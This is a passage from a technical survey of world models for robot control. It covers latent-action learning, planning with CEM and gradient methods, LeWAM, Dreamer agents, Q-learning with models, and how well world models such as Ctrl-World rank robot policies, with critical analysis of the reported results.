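A policy trained on codes outputs a code, which a decoder must turn into a motor command. Planning with a world model requires the reverse mapping, because the planner proposes motor commands and each must be turned into a code before the world model can predict its result.

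The policies in LAPO and Genie needed only a couple of hundred labelled steps, in games with a small set of possible actions. Robot policies usually need more. *From Video to Control* (2026) describes how the robot policy LAPA first learns to predict codes from an image and a written instruction. Its developers then replace the output layer with one for real actions and fine-tune the policy on a comparatively small labelled robot dataset. Nikulin and colleagues report that LAPA outperformed OpenVLA, a policy pretrained on labelled robot data, even when LAPA was pretrained only on videos of people handling objects.

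For world models, averaging works when there are few actions. For continuous actions, Gao and colleagues trained a small network to convert each command into a code, using 100 labelled driving trajectories. Garrido and colleagues built a similar converter for a world model trained only on web video, and found that it needed the preceding frame as well as the command. Their codes describe motion relative to the camera, so the same arm movement needs a different code when the camera is in a different position. Given only the command, the converter converged to a code that produced no movement.

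With that input, the total movement in their planner's three-step plans for a Franka arm differed from the recorded movement by 0.10 metres on average. Among models trained with real actions, V-JEPA 2-AC had an error of 0.15 metres and the best had 0.05. No robot carried out the plans. The converter also trained on 768,000 short clips from the labelled Droid collection, counting repeats, so the result does not show that a few labels would be enough.

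### Camera motion and other distractors

The main objection to latent actions is that the code captures whatever changed, whether or not the agent caused it. Suppose a bright bar ten pixels wide shares the strip with the point and jumps ten pixels left or right at random. A one-bit code can give the direction of the bar or the point, but not both. If it omits the bar's direction, each of 20 pixels is bright half the time, and the expected squared error is $20 \times \tfrac14 = 5$. If it omits the point's direction, this is true of only two pixels, and the error is 0.5. Training will therefore use the code for the bar's direction. The narrow code that prevents copying makes this problem worse.

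A code inferred from a pair of frames can capture changes other than the agent's action. LAPO showed a mild form of this problem. In games where the view follows the player, the codes also had to carry the newly revealed scenery, and their clusters were more fragmented. In Garrido and colleagues' work on web videos, a code could represent a person walking into the room. A separate model, trained only on robot recordings, inferred its own code from a video of a person entering and predicted a robot arm instead. Such codes are useful for prediction, but a planner that searched over them directly could choose one in which someone other than the agent moves the object. Averaging codes over many examples, as AdaWorld does, should cancel changes unrelated to the action, but not changes that regularly accompany it, such as a person stepping back whenever the arm swings.

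Nikulin and colleagues measured the effect on four simulated bodies, with videos playing in the background, a shaking camera and changing body colours. They scored each policy against one trained on the true actions in all 5,000 recordings per task. LAPO did worse than imitating the few labelled recordings alone. They then made several changes to LAPO, including predicting representations instead of pixels and widening the code from 128 to 8,192 numbers. A linear probe could recover the true action about eight times as accurately, and the policy's score roughly doubled, but the policy was still only slightly better than imitation alone. The wide code contained the action along with everything else that moved, and the policy had to predict all of it.

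Action labels helped much more when they were also used to train the codes. Nikulin and colleagues used the same labels as before, covering about 2.5% of the data, but now trained the codes so that a linear layer could recover the true action from them. The policy reached 44% of the score achieved with full labels, higher than every alternative they tested. *LAFP* (2026) cites several studies in which labels for around 10% of the data substantially improved imitation.

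This is only a partial fix, since more than half of the score was still missing. Nikulin and colleagues also tuned the latent-action methods using the true actions for the whole dataset, which would not be available in practice. When they pretrained on three of the bodies and used labels from the fourth, the result was no better than training a policy from scratch to imitate the labeled actions. That is a problem for learning from web video, which rarely shows the same body as the robot's.

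Other remedies try to avoid action labels. Some systems that *LAFP* reviews give the inverse model the difference between the frames, or use written instructions or estimated motion to direct the code towards the task. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) analyses training objectives that keep the code the same when only the background differs, and proves that in linear models these objectives bring the code closer to the true action. *World Models as Native Latent Action Models* (2026) uses one pretrained video model as both the inverse and the forward model, and trains it on pairs that differ only in motion. This model recovered actions better than earlier latent-action models on the LARY benchmark. Training on motion alone should keep differences in colour and texture out of the code, but the code could still include motion caused by a shaking camera.

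## Planning with a learned model

A planner searches for actions whose predicted result matches a goal. In most work that doesn't use rewards, the goal is an image of the desired end state, and the planner compares the image's representation with the predicted one.

### One planning cycle

The planner encodes the current frame $o_t$ and the goal image $o_{\text{goal}}$ with the model's encoder $f$. It then looks for the $H$ actions that minimise

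$$C(a_1,\dots,a_H) = \lVert \hat z_H - f(o_{\text{goal}}) \rVert^2, \qquad \hat z_0 = f(o_t), \quad \hat z_k = g(\hat z_{k-1}, a_k),$$

where $g$ is the predictor. The model's weights stay fixed during the search. Only the last prediction affects the cost, so two plans that end in the same place are equally good whatever happens on the way.

The cross-entropy method (CEM) searches for a plan by sampling many action sequences from a normal distribution. It runs each sequence through the model, keeps the ones that score best on the planning objective, and fits a new distribution to them. After several rounds, the samples cluster around one plan. Model predictive control (MPC) repeats this search from each new frame.

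```
repeat until the agent reaches the goal or runs out of steps:
    z, z_goal = encode(current frame), encode(goal image)
    mean, spread = 0, 1              # one pair for each number in the plan
    repeat J times:
        draw N action sequences from Normal(mean, spread)
        for each sequence a[1], ..., a[H]:
            z_hat = z
            for k = 1, ..., H:
                z_hat = predict(z_hat, a[k])
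            cost = distance(z_hat, z_goal)
        keep the K sequences with the lowest cost
        mean, spread = their average and standard deviation
    execute the first action (or first few) of mean
```

For LeWorldModel, Maes and colleagues draw 300 action sequences per round and keep 30. They run 30 rounds on Push-T and 10 on the other tasks. A plan has five actions, each a block of five movements, so it covers 25 environment steps. The agent executes the whole plan before making another, so with 50 steps it plans only twice.

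CEM can settle on a plan that is better than its neighbours but not the best available. It also becomes harder to use as the number of values to choose grows, because random samples then rarely land near a good plan.

### Why replanning helps

Suppose the point on the line starts at 0 and the goal image shows it at 1.8. The true rule is $x' = x + a$, but the model has learned $x' = x + 0.9a$. With a horizon of two steps, the predicted end position is $0.9(a_1 + a_2)$. The first round of CEM might include these four sequences:

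| Sampled actions | Predicted end | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| (1.3, 0.4) | 1.53 | 0.07 |
| (0.7, 1.6) | 2.07 | 0.07 |
| (0.2, −0.5) | −0.27 | 4.28 |
| (−1.1, 0.6) | −0.45 | 5.06 |

The two best plans average to (1, 1), so the next round samples around that plan. Its predicted endpoint is exactly 1.8, so the planner has no basis for changing it.

If the agent executes the whole plan, the point ends at 2, which is 0.2 too far. If the agent replans after the first action, the new frame shows the point at 1 instead of the predicted 0.9. The planner solves $1 + 0.9a = 1.8$, which gives $a = 0.89$, and the point ends at 1.89. Replanning cuts the error from 0.2 to about 0.09 with the same model.

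More generally, let the model's rule be $x' = x + ca$, and let $e$ be the remaining distance to the goal. The planner chooses $a = e/c$, which leaves a distance of

$$e' = e\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right).$$

With $c = 0.9$, each further replanned step makes the error nine times smaller and reverses its sign. With $c = 0.4$, each step makes the error 1.5 times larger, so the point overshoots the goal by more each time. If $c$ is negative, the model predicts the wrong direction and the point moves further away with each step. Replanning therefore corrects moderate errors in the predicted size of an action's effect, but it fails if the model gets the direction wrong or predicts less than half of the true effect.

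V-JEPA 2-AC shows a similar error on a real robot. In one test, the correct movement was 10 cm sideways, but the planner's cost was lowest at about 5 cm. If the planner always chose half the necessary movement, replanning would halve the remaining distance at each step. Assran and colleagues report that the gripper approached its goal steadily in three such tests and came within 4 cm of it each time.

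### V-JEPA 2-AC on robot arms in two laboratories

Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC on a Franka arm in each of two laboratories. Each robot used the same model weights and one low-resolution camera. They ran each task ten times per laboratory, varying the object positions and starting poses.

The planner received one goal image when the task was to grasp an object or to move one already in the gripper. For pick and place, it received three, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. It used the first image as its goal for 4 time steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4.

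Assran and colleagues compared V-JEPA 2-AC with Octo and Cosmos. Octo is a policy that imitates recorded behaviour. Its developers trained it on more than a million robot recordings, and Assran and colleagues trained it further on Droid. Cosmos is a video-generation model that they adapted to robot actions with the same data and used with CEM. The comparison with Cosmos therefore tests whether planning works as well with a model that generates video. The table shows success rates in per cent.

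| Task | Octo (both labs) | V-JEPA 2-AC (lab 1) | V-JEPA 2-AC (lab 2) | Cosmos (lab 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Grasp a cup | 15 | 70 | 60 | 0 |
| Grasp a box | 0 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Move while holding the cup | 15 | 90 | 60 | – |
| Move while holding the box | 70 | 80 | 70 | – |
| Pick and place the cup | 15 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Pick and place the box | 10 | 80 | 50 | 0 |

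V-JEPA 2-AC did at least as well as both alternatives on every task, and its lead on the cup tasks is too large to be chance. But ten trials give only a rough estimate of a success rate; eight successes, for example, are compatible with a true rate of about 45% to 97%.

The grasping figures are also hard to reconcile with those for pick and place. With the box, the robot completed only 5 of 20 grasping trials across both laboratories but 13 of 20 pick-and-place trials, which also require grasping. The starting positions or the criteria for success probably differed between the two tasks.

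The three goal images supplied part of the plan. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that pick and place without intermediate images would require planning further ahead, since the gripper may have to move away from its position in the final image. RoboJEPA's planner received only the final image, and no version of RoboJEPA completed more than 31% of its pick-and-place trials. The robots' surroundings and objects differed, so the difference in results is only suggestive.

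According to Assran and colleagues, planning further ahead is difficult because prediction errors accumulate over a rollout and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. They note that the model needs a photograph of the goal, though people might prefer to describe it in words. It must also infer the direction of the robot's axes from the image, which is ambiguous when the robot's base is out of view. The team tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked for all the experiments.

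### Planning time

Planning one action took 4 minutes with Cosmos, which generates pixels, and 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2-AC. At these speeds, planning an 18-action pick-and-place attempt takes 72 minutes with Cosmos and about 5 minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC.

The difference in time per prediction is even greater. Both planners looked one action ahead and ran ten rounds of CEM, but V-JEPA 2-AC evaluated 800 candidates per round and Cosmos only 80, so each candidate took about 2 milliseconds with V-JEPA 2-AC and 300 with Cosmos. Cosmos's poor results with objects may partly reflect this smaller search, so the trials do not show that its predictions were worse. Generating video made an equally thorough search impractical for Cosmos, because it would have taken 40 minutes per action.

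Maes and colleagues report that LeWorldModel completes a plan in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. On Push-T, that plan involves $300 \times 30 \times 5 = 45{,}000$ predictions. LeWorldModel is faster mainly because its representation is much smaller. With the same amount of computation for planning, it did far better than DINO-WM on Push-T and OGBench-Cube. V-JEPA 2-AC's 16 seconds are not directly comparable, since its predictor is 30 times larger and it worked from real camera images instead of simple simulated scenes.

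### Which design choices matter

The systems above differ in many ways at once, so their results do not show which choices affected performance. Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, started from DINO-WM and changed one component at a time. They tested on simulated mazes, Push-T, the Metaworld arm and the Robocasa kitchen, and on 16 videos of a real Franka arm. For the videos, they measured how closely the planned actions matched the recorded ones, without running the plans on a robot.

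CEM with squared distance was the best planner overall. Squared distance consistently beat absolute distance, which V-JEPA 2-AC uses. Without tuning, the automatic search tool NeverGrad did about as well as CEM on Robocasa and the real videos, but worse in the mazes and on Push-T.

DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from still images, were the best encoders and clearly outperformed V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2, which learn from video. Terver and colleagues suggest that the DINO encoders separate objects more sharply, so a moving object changes only a few vectors and is easier to predict. RoboJEPA's developers gave a similar reason for preferring V-JEPA 2.1 to V-JEPA 2. The comparison may understate what video encoders can do, because each one received the same frame twice as a two-frame clip and so could not use motion. Repeating the frame still worked better than the other encoding methods that Terver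 and colleagues tried.

Several training choices had different effects in simulation and on real recordings:

| Choice | Simulated tasks | Real robot recordings (Droid) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest rollout used in training | 2 steps | 6 steps |
| Frames of context in training | 3 | 5 |
| Larger encoder and predictor | no benefit | better plans |

Adding a second frame of context, which reveals velocity, greatly improved the plans. Longer contexts eventually made them worse, partly because fewer recordings are long enough to use. Proprioception helped wherever it was tested.

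They combined the best settings into one recipe for simulation and another for real recordings. The table shows success rates in per cent, except in the last row, which scores agreement with the recorded actions.

| Task | DINO-WM | V-JEPA 2-AC | Combined settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 82 | – | 84 |
| Wall | 64 | – | 79 |
| Push-T | 66 | – | 70 |
| Metaworld, reach | 45 | – | 58 |
| Metaworld, reach around a wall | 35 | – | 42 |
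| Robocasa, reach | 19 | 16 | 25 |
| Robocasa, place | 22 | 33 | 31 |
| Real Franka videos (score) | 39 | 43 | 48 |

The combined settings beat DINO-WM on every task, but V-JEPA 2-AC did slightly better on placing objects in Robocasa. For these tests, Terver and colleagues retrained V-JEPA 2-AC after fixing a bug in its rollout loss. They also chose their settings on the same tasks they used for the final comparison, which favours their own model. Some gains are small compared with the variation between runs. On the Robocasa reaching task, the combined settings led DINO-WM by 6 points, but their spread was 17 points.

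### Where distance to a goal image misleads

Terver and colleagues observed that a model may accurately predict the results of a long sequence of actions and still fail at planning. The planner minimises a distance between representations, and a smaller distance does not always mean the agent is closer to completing the task.

One problem occurs close to the goal. On Metaworld, the arm reached the right area and then moved back and forth without settling, because the last small movements hardly changed the representation. Proprioception reduced this problem. With it, the planner can minimise

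$$C = C_{\text{image}} + \alpha\, C_{\text{body}},$$

where the second term compares the arm's predicted pose with its pose at the goal, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. This gives a precise measure of where the arm is, but it does not help when the small remaining error concerns an object that the robot has no sensor for.

Walls cause a different problem. If a wall separates the agent from the goal, the agent may have to move away from the goal to reach a door. A planner whose horizon is too short to reach the door gives the best score to a plan that pushes the agent against the wall. Replanning does not help, because the same plan scores best again from the new position.

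Contact makes the cost flat over large regions. Suppose the point can push a block that sits at 5, and the task is to get the block to 7. Every plan that stops before 5 leaves the block where it was, so all these plans have the same cost if the cost depends only on the block's position. Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) argue in *LeWAM* that CEM has almost nothing to rank its sampled plans by if none of them touches the object in a useful way.

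Goal images can also make a test too easy. The usual success criterion in OGBench-Cube checks only the cube's position. Fu and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing succeeded in 42.7% of trials when the goal image came from 25 steps later in the recording, because the cube had often barely moved. When they also required the gripper to be in the right place, this figure fell to 2.7%. LeWorldModel's published success rate of 74% was measured with goals at the same distance, so much of it may reflect trials that required no action. Under the stricter criterion, the model still succeeded in 63.8% of trials, far more than the agent that did nothing.

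### Rewards and learned values

Instead of measuring distance, a planner can estimate how much reward the agent will eventually collect. If the model predicts a reward $\hat r_k$ after each action, the planner maximises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{H} \gamma^{k-1}\, \hat r_k \;+\; \gamma^{H}\, V(\hat z_H),$$

where the discount $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The value function $V$ is a network that estimates the reward still to come after the last predicted state. It lets a short plan take distant consequences into account.

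In the example with the wall, a position against the wall may look close to the goal but be 30 steps away through the door. If the agent receives a reward of 1 at the goal and $\gamma = 0.9$, the value of that position is $0.9^{30} \approx 0.04$. A position in the doorway, 10 steps from the goal, has a value of about 0.35, so the planner will head for the door even if the goal lies beyond its horizon.

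TD-MPC2, a system for continuous control, plans by sampling short action sequences with a variant of CEM and adding a learned value at the end of each. It also learns a policy, which contributes some of the candidate sequences.

MuZero, which DeepMind developed for Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, uses a tree search instead. Each branch of the tree is a possible action, and the model predicts the resulting state and reward. The search repeatedly follows branches down the tree, favouring actions that have a high probability under a learned policy, have led to high values or have seldom been tried. When it reaches a new state, it adds that state to the tree and uses the value network's estimate to update the values of the actions that led there. The agent then usually plays the action that the search visited most often. This method suits games with discrete moves better than a robot arm whose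 actions can take any value in a range.

MuZero's representation only has to support accurate predictions of reward, value and the choice of action. It doesn't have to reproduce the frame or match an encoding of the next one. The drawback is that both MuZero and TD-MPC2 need rewards in their training data. A game supplies a score, but someone has to define a reward for tidying a kitchen, and in a simulator that reward often comes from privileged state. According to Terver and colleagues, DINO-WM planned better than TD-MPC2 when neither had reward labels. That result is weak evidence of how well TD-MPC2 plans with rewards, which it was designed to use.

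Values can also be learned for goal images. Maes and colleagues used two such methods for comparison, whose reward depends only on the current frame and the goal. They used the learned values to train policies, not to score a planner's rollouts.

### Following the gradient

CEM treats the model as a black box that returns a cost for each plan. But the predictor is a neural network, so a planner can also calculate how a small change in each action would change the cost, and adjust the whole plan accordingly:

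$$a_k \leftarrow a_k - \eta\, \frac{\partial C}{\partial a_k},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. In the two-step example, the cost is $(0.9(a_1+a_2) - 1.8)^2$. Starting from (0, 0), its derivative with respect to each action is −3.24. One step with $\eta = 0.3$ gives the plan (0.97, 0.97), with a predicted end of 1.75. A single calculation has come close to the goal, whereas CEM would need many samples.

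Gradient-based planning works when the cost falls smoothly towards the goal. In Terver and colleagues' tests, the gradient method Adam was the best planner on Metaworld, where the arm can usually move straight to its target. In the mazes and on Push-T, gradient methods did very poorly because they got stuck in local minima. They also did clearly worse than sampling on the real robot videos. In the example with the block at 5, the derivative of the block's cost is zero for every plan that stops short of the block, so it doesn't show how to improve the plan. A sampling planner might still touch the block by chance.

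### LeWAM

LeWAM, which Fu and colleagues released in October 2026, samples plans from a learned distribution of plausible actions and then improves each one with a few gradient steps.

LeWAM has about 17 million parameters and trains its encoder, predictor and policy together. The encoder and predictor learn much as in LeWorldModel. The policy learns by flow matching. Training mixes a recorded sequence of ten actions $A$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

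$$A^{(s)} = (1-s)\,\epsilon + s\,A, \qquad 0 \le s \le 1,$$

and the network learns to predict the direction from noise to action, $A - \epsilon$. To generate actions, it starts from pure noise and follows the predicted direction in eight small steps. Different noise leads to different actions, so the policy can represent several ways of reaching a goal. In a test with two doors, half of the demonstrations went through each door. The flow-matching policy used both, while a policy trained to predict a single average action mostly used one and sometimes hit the wall.

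During planning, the policy proposes actions, the predictor computes the resulting state, and the policy continues from there until the plan is complete. Five gradient steps then lower each plan's cost, with a small penalty that discourages moving far from what the policy proposed. The agent executes the first five actions of the best plan and then plans again.

Across ten simulated tasks, LeWAM succeeded in 93.5% of trials and LeWorldModel with CEM in 50.9%. The difference was largest on tasks with complicated contact, such as passing objects between two arms, where LeWAM reached 83.3% and LeWorldModel 2.8%. On four tasks, Fu and colleagues also moved the goal further from the start. The table shows success rates in per cent.

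| Task | LeWorldModel, 25 steps | LeWAM, 25 steps | LeWorldModel, 100 steps | LeWAM, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 69 | 95 | 3 | 43 |
| Cube | 100 | 100 | 4 | 82 |
| Scene (cube, drawer, window, buttons) | 45 | 83 | 36 | 56 |
| Puzzle (pressing buttons) | 10 | 74 | 1 | 3 |

LeWAM's average at 100 steps is 46%, but this comes mainly from Cube and Scene. On Puzzle, neither system can plan that far.

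The policy accounts for much of this success. When Fu and colleagues ran it without planning, it succeeded in 86.7% of trials on the same four tasks with nearby goals. Planning raised this to 91.5%, mostly because success on Push-T rose from 85% to 99%. LeWAM's predictor is not consistently better than LeWorldModel's. When both used CEM without the policy, LeWAM scored higher on Cube (86% compared with 64%) but lower on Push-T (84% compared with 92%).

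The tests also suit a policy that imitates recordings, because each goal image comes from the same recording as the starting frame, so the recorded actions are known to lead from one to the other. The policy also receives the number of steps remaining. A goal that requires unusual behaviour, such as avoiding the block when the model was trained on pushing it, would show whether the learned proposals help or hinder planning. Fu and colleagues list unfamiliar objects, camera positions and contacts for future tests.

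LeWAM's planner took about 20 milliseconds per plan, while LeWorldModel's took 414 to 771 milliseconds on the same type of processor. Fu and colleagues calculate an average speed-up of 32 times, but they timed LeWorldModel with 30 rounds of CEM on all four tasks, whereas Maes and colleagues used 10 on every task except Push-T. With 10 rounds, the speed-up on Cube would be about 12 times instead of 37.

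Fu and colleagues also tested LeWAM on a real arm, with 30 trials on each of three tasks. It succeeded in 33% of trials, compared with 39% for Diffusion Policy and 29% for π0.5, both trained on the same demonstrations. The robot used only LeWAM's policy in these trials, not its planner, so the evidence for the planner comes entirely from simulation.

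## Training and testing policies inside the model

A planner has to run the world model every time the agent acts. Engineers can also use the model in advance, as an environment for training a policy or testing a finished one.

### Dreamer's training loop

Ha and Schmidhuber's controller for the shooter game practised inside a model that stayed fixed. In the Dreamer agents, the model and the policy improve together. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the third version, DreamerV3. It combines PlaNet's recurrent state-space model with two more networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a value function, which estimates the reward still to come. Training repeats five steps:

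1. The actor plays in the real environment, and the agent stores the frames, actions and rewards.
2. The world model learns from the stored sequences to reconstruct frames and predict rewards.
3. The encoder turns stored frames into model states, which serve as starting points.
4. From each starting point, the actor picks an action, and the model samples the next state and predicts the reward. This continues for 16 steps without generating any images.
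5. The critic and the actor learn from these imagined rollouts.

In the last step, the agent works backwards through each rollout and calculates a return for every state,

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma\,\big((1-\lambda)\,v_{t+1} + \lambda\,R_{t+1}\big), \qquad R_T = v_T .$$

Here $r_t$ is the predicted reward for the action at step $t$, $v_{t+1}$ is the critic's value estimate for the next state, and $\gamma$ is the discount. The formula omits a factor that handles episodes that end. With $\lambda = 0$, the return uses one predicted reward and the critic's estimate for the next state. With $\lambda = 1$, it uses every predicted reward in the rollout and the critic's estimate only for the final state.

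The critic learns to predict these returns. The actor becomes more likely to choose actions whose return was higher than the critic's estimate, and less likely to choose the others. Suppose the point is at 5, the goal is at 9 and the critic's estimate is 0.6. If a rollout that starts with $+2$ returns 0.9 and one that starts with $-2$ returns 0.4, the actor will choose $+2$ more often.

Short rollouts limit how far the model's errors can grow, but they make training depend heavily on the critic. DreamerV3 uses imagined rollouts of 16 steps and a discount of 0.997. If an agent earns one point at every step forever, its discounted total is about 333 points. The rollout supplies about 16 of those points, or 5%, and the critic estimates the rest.

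Compared with planning, training a policy inside the model moves computation from run time to training time. The trained DreamerV3 agent still needs part of the world model, because its actor takes the model state as input rather than the raw frame, but the agent no longer predicts what its actions will do.

Using a trained policy instead of planning makes the agent less flexible. LeWorldModel's planner can work towards a new goal image immediately, whereas a policy trained for one reward needs more training when the reward changes. The policy also keeps whatever it learned from the model's wrong predictions. DreamerV3 helps to correct this by running the policy in the real environment. A policy that relies on a false prediction will fail there, and the failure will enter the training data.

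### Dreamer 4

Dreamer 4 does without this correction. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) wanted an agent that could learn entirely from recordings, because letting a half-trained robot practise in the real world can be unsafe. They tested it on finding diamonds in the video game Minecraft, a task that takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. DreamerV3 had already found diamonds, but it used 1,400 hours of its own play and simplified crafting commands.

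The recordings were 2,541 hours of play by paid contractors, all with the actions recorded. They also included a log of game events, from which Hafner and colleagues defined 20 tasks and their rewards. Training had three phases:

- The world model, with 2 billion parameters, learned to predict the video from the actions.
- The agent learned to imitate the players on each task and to predict the rewards.
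- The policy practised on imagined rollouts while the main network stayed fixed. A penalty kept it close to the imitation policy.

Hafner and colleagues then ran 1,000 one-hour episodes in the real game. Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. They describe it as the first agent to find diamonds without practicing in the game.

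For comparison, an imitation policy built on Gemma 3, a pretrained vision-language model, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. VPT, which learned from 270,000 hours of web video labelled with estimated actions, rarely got beyond making sticks. The comparison with VPT favours Dreamer 4, because VPT received no task. Dreamer 4 received a prepared sequence of tasks leading up to the diamond, so the researchers supplied part of its long-term plan.

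Comparing Dreamer 4 with its own policy before the third phase better measures what imagined practice adds, because the network and data were the same. Practice made the agent more successful and faster, and it helped more with items that are harder to obtain.

Hafner and colleagues also had a person play inside the world model. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the large version of Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model. Oasis tended to add large structures after the player had placed a few blocks. Dreamer 4's model has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change. It runs at 21 frames per second on one data-centre processor. But *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field since updated to cover Dreamer 4, lists its disadvantage as slower sampling than in earlier Dreamers.

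A separate experiment tested how many action labels the world model needs. Hafner and colleagues trained it on all the video but included the actions for only 100 hours, about 4% of the total. The model achieved 85% of the improvement that came from labelling everything on one measure of image accuracy, and all of it on another. The experiment tested predictions over 16 frames, and the agent that found diamonds used all the labels.

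### Q-learning with a world model

In *Q-Learning with World Models*, Dong, Jia and colleagues (2026) argue against training a policy on imagined rollouts because the policy absorbs the model's errors. Their method, QWM, trains the policy only on real experience and uses the world model to choose among the policy's proposals.

QWM relies on a Q-function, $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. At each decision, the policy proposes several actions, and the world model predicts the state $s'$ that each leads to. The policy then proposes further actions from there. QWM scores each of the original actions by

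$$\text{score}(a) = \tfrac12\Big(Q(s,a) + r + \lambda V(s')\Big),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the step and QWM calculates $V(s')$ in the same way from the next level of the search.

A search two levels deep with $\lambda = 0.2$ generally worked best. In tasks that give a reward only at the end, these settings put 89% of the weight on $Q(s,a)$, which doesn't depend on the world model. The model's predictions mainly help choose between actions with similar Q-values.

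On four simulated robot tasks, QWM learned faster than the two methods it builds on, neither of which uses a world model. Within the same number of training steps, TD-MPC2 and another agent with a learned model succeeded only at lifting an object. The agents on these tasks received object positions as privileged state. Dong and colleagues also tested QWM with camera images on five other tasks, where it learned faster overall than the same method without the model. In those tests, they used the search only while collecting training data, because running it with a 5-billion-parameter video model took too much computation to use it in the final tests as well.

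### Testing policies in Ctrl-World

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) built *Ctrl-World*, a world model for testing robot policies, and trained it on 95,599 recordings from Droid, about a fifth of them failures. Robot policies often use several cameras, so Ctrl-World generates three views together, including one from the robot's wrist. The wrist view shows contact with objects up close, and including it made the predictions more accurate. The model also receives earlier frames with the arm's pose in each, so it can look up what a place looked like when the arm was last there.

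Guo and colleagues ran three published policies on seven tasks, both in the model and on a real arm in a laboratory that was not in the training data. The table gives real and imagined success rates in per cent.

| Task | π0: real / imagined | π0-FAST: real / imagined | π0.5: real / imagined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 70 / 55 | 85 / 70 | 85 / 70 |
| Fold a towel | 40 / 20 | 55 / 40 | 75 / 65 |
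| Put an object in a drawer | 5 / 0 | 15 / 5 | 80 / 30 |
| Wipe the table | 20 / 0 | 50 / 35 | 80 / 65 |
| Close a laptop | 15 / 0 | 50 / 0 | 70 / 5 |
| Pull out a tissue | 30 / 20 | 10 / 0 | 75 / 50 |
| Stack objects | 60 / 40 | 70 / 55 | 65 / 55 |
| Average | 34 / 19 | 48 / 29 | 76 / 49 |

Across the 21 pairs, the correlation is 0.83. The model never puts two policies in the wrong order on a task, although it sometimes gives them equal scores. But it underestimates every success rate, and the average is 32% in the model compared with 53% in reality. Guo and colleagues attribute the gap to imprecise simulation of physics, such as collisions and sliding objects. In reality, the policies also tend to try again after a failed attempt, which the model does not always reproduce.

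Guo and colleagues then used Ctrl-World to improve π0.5 on instructions and objects that it handled poorly. For each task, they generated 400 attempts with reworded instructions or different starting positions. People selected 25 to 50 successful attempts, and the policy learned to imitate them. Its real-world success rate rose from 38.7% to 83.4%. Success rose most, from 29% to 88%, on instructions that refer to an object by its location, such as "the object on the far-left side".

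These tasks suit an imperfect model because the policy could already pick up objects and mainly had to learn which one the instruction meant. Guo and colleagues do not expect Ctrl-World to be accurate enough to improve the policy's movements on familiar instructions. People also judged every attempt, so the training signal came from human judgment as well as the model.

### The Interactive World Simulator

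Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, trained a separate small model for each task. Each model learned from about 600 recordings of a person moving a real robot, which took about six hours to collect. The models run at 15 frames per second on a consumer graphics card and stay stable for more than ten minutes.

They tested four kinds of policy at several stages of training on four tasks: pushing a T-shaped block, threading a rope through clips, grasping a mug and sweeping up a pile. They ran each policy from 20 starting arrangements of the objects. The correlation between scores in the model and in reality ranged from 0.85 to 0.99 across the tasks. On every task except block pushing, policies scored slightly higher in the model than in reality, whereas Ctrl-World underestimated performance.

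High correlations are easier to achieve in this test because it includes partly trained policies, which widen the range of scores, and because the 20 arrangements came from the model's training distribution. The correlations are therefore weak evidence that the model can reliably compare two good policies in an unfamiliar situation.

Wang and colleagues also had people control the imagined robot to record demonstrations. They trained some policies on 100 of these demonstrations and others on 100 real ones. The table shows the policies' average scores on real robots, in per cent.

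| Policy | Generated demonstrations | Real demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 87.9 | 90.3 |
| ACT | 76.2 | 73.6 |
| π0.5 | 73.1 | 88.8 |

Wang and colleagues call the results comparable. This fits the first two policies, but π0.5 lost almost 16 points. Generated demonstrations also still require real data, since each model first needed 600 real recordings, six times as many as the policies used. The method saves robot time only if people use the same model for many more demonstrations or tests.

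Companies also use world models for testing. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, announced one in February 2026. Waymo says the model builds on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and generates camera images and readings from lidar, a laser distance sensor, so engineers can simulate events too rare or dangerous to stage on a road.

### When a ranking can be trusted

A model that halves every policy's success rate still ranks the policies correctly, but the order can change if the error depends on how a policy behaves. Suppose one policy succeeds 70% of the time, but half of its successes come on second attempts, which the model fails to reproduce. Another succeeds 60% of the time, and all of its successes come on first attempts. The model would score them at 35% and 60%, so the worse policy would appear better. Ctrl-World handles repeated attempts poorly, which could cause such a reversal, although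 none appears in Guo and colleagues' results.

A model may also be too inaccurate on a task to distinguish between policies. In Ctrl-World, π0 and π0-FAST both score zero at closing a laptop, although their real success rates are 15% and 50%. Such errors also make imagined scores unreliable for comparing tasks. π0.5 closes a real laptop more often than it stacks real objects, but its imagined scores are 5% for closing the laptop and 55% for stacking.

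Small differences between success rates need extra caution. The rates for Ctrl-World are all multiples of 5%, so each probably comes from about 20 trials. Near 50%, the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Running more imagined trials is easy and reduces this noise, but not the model's bias.

A world model's ranking of policies is most reliable when the policies behave similarly, start from situations the model has learned, and differ widely in success rate. Real trials of a few of the policies can check the ranking and show how far the predicted success rates are off. A correction based on those trials may not carry over to another task. A policy trained inside the model needs a separate test because it may share the model's errors.

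### World-action models

A world-action model generates both the future frames and the robot's actions. A joint design generates them together from noise, with each influencing the other at every step. A two-stage design splits the joint distribution and generates one before the other. It either generates a video of the task going well and then infers the actions that would produce it, or generates the actions and then predicts the video.

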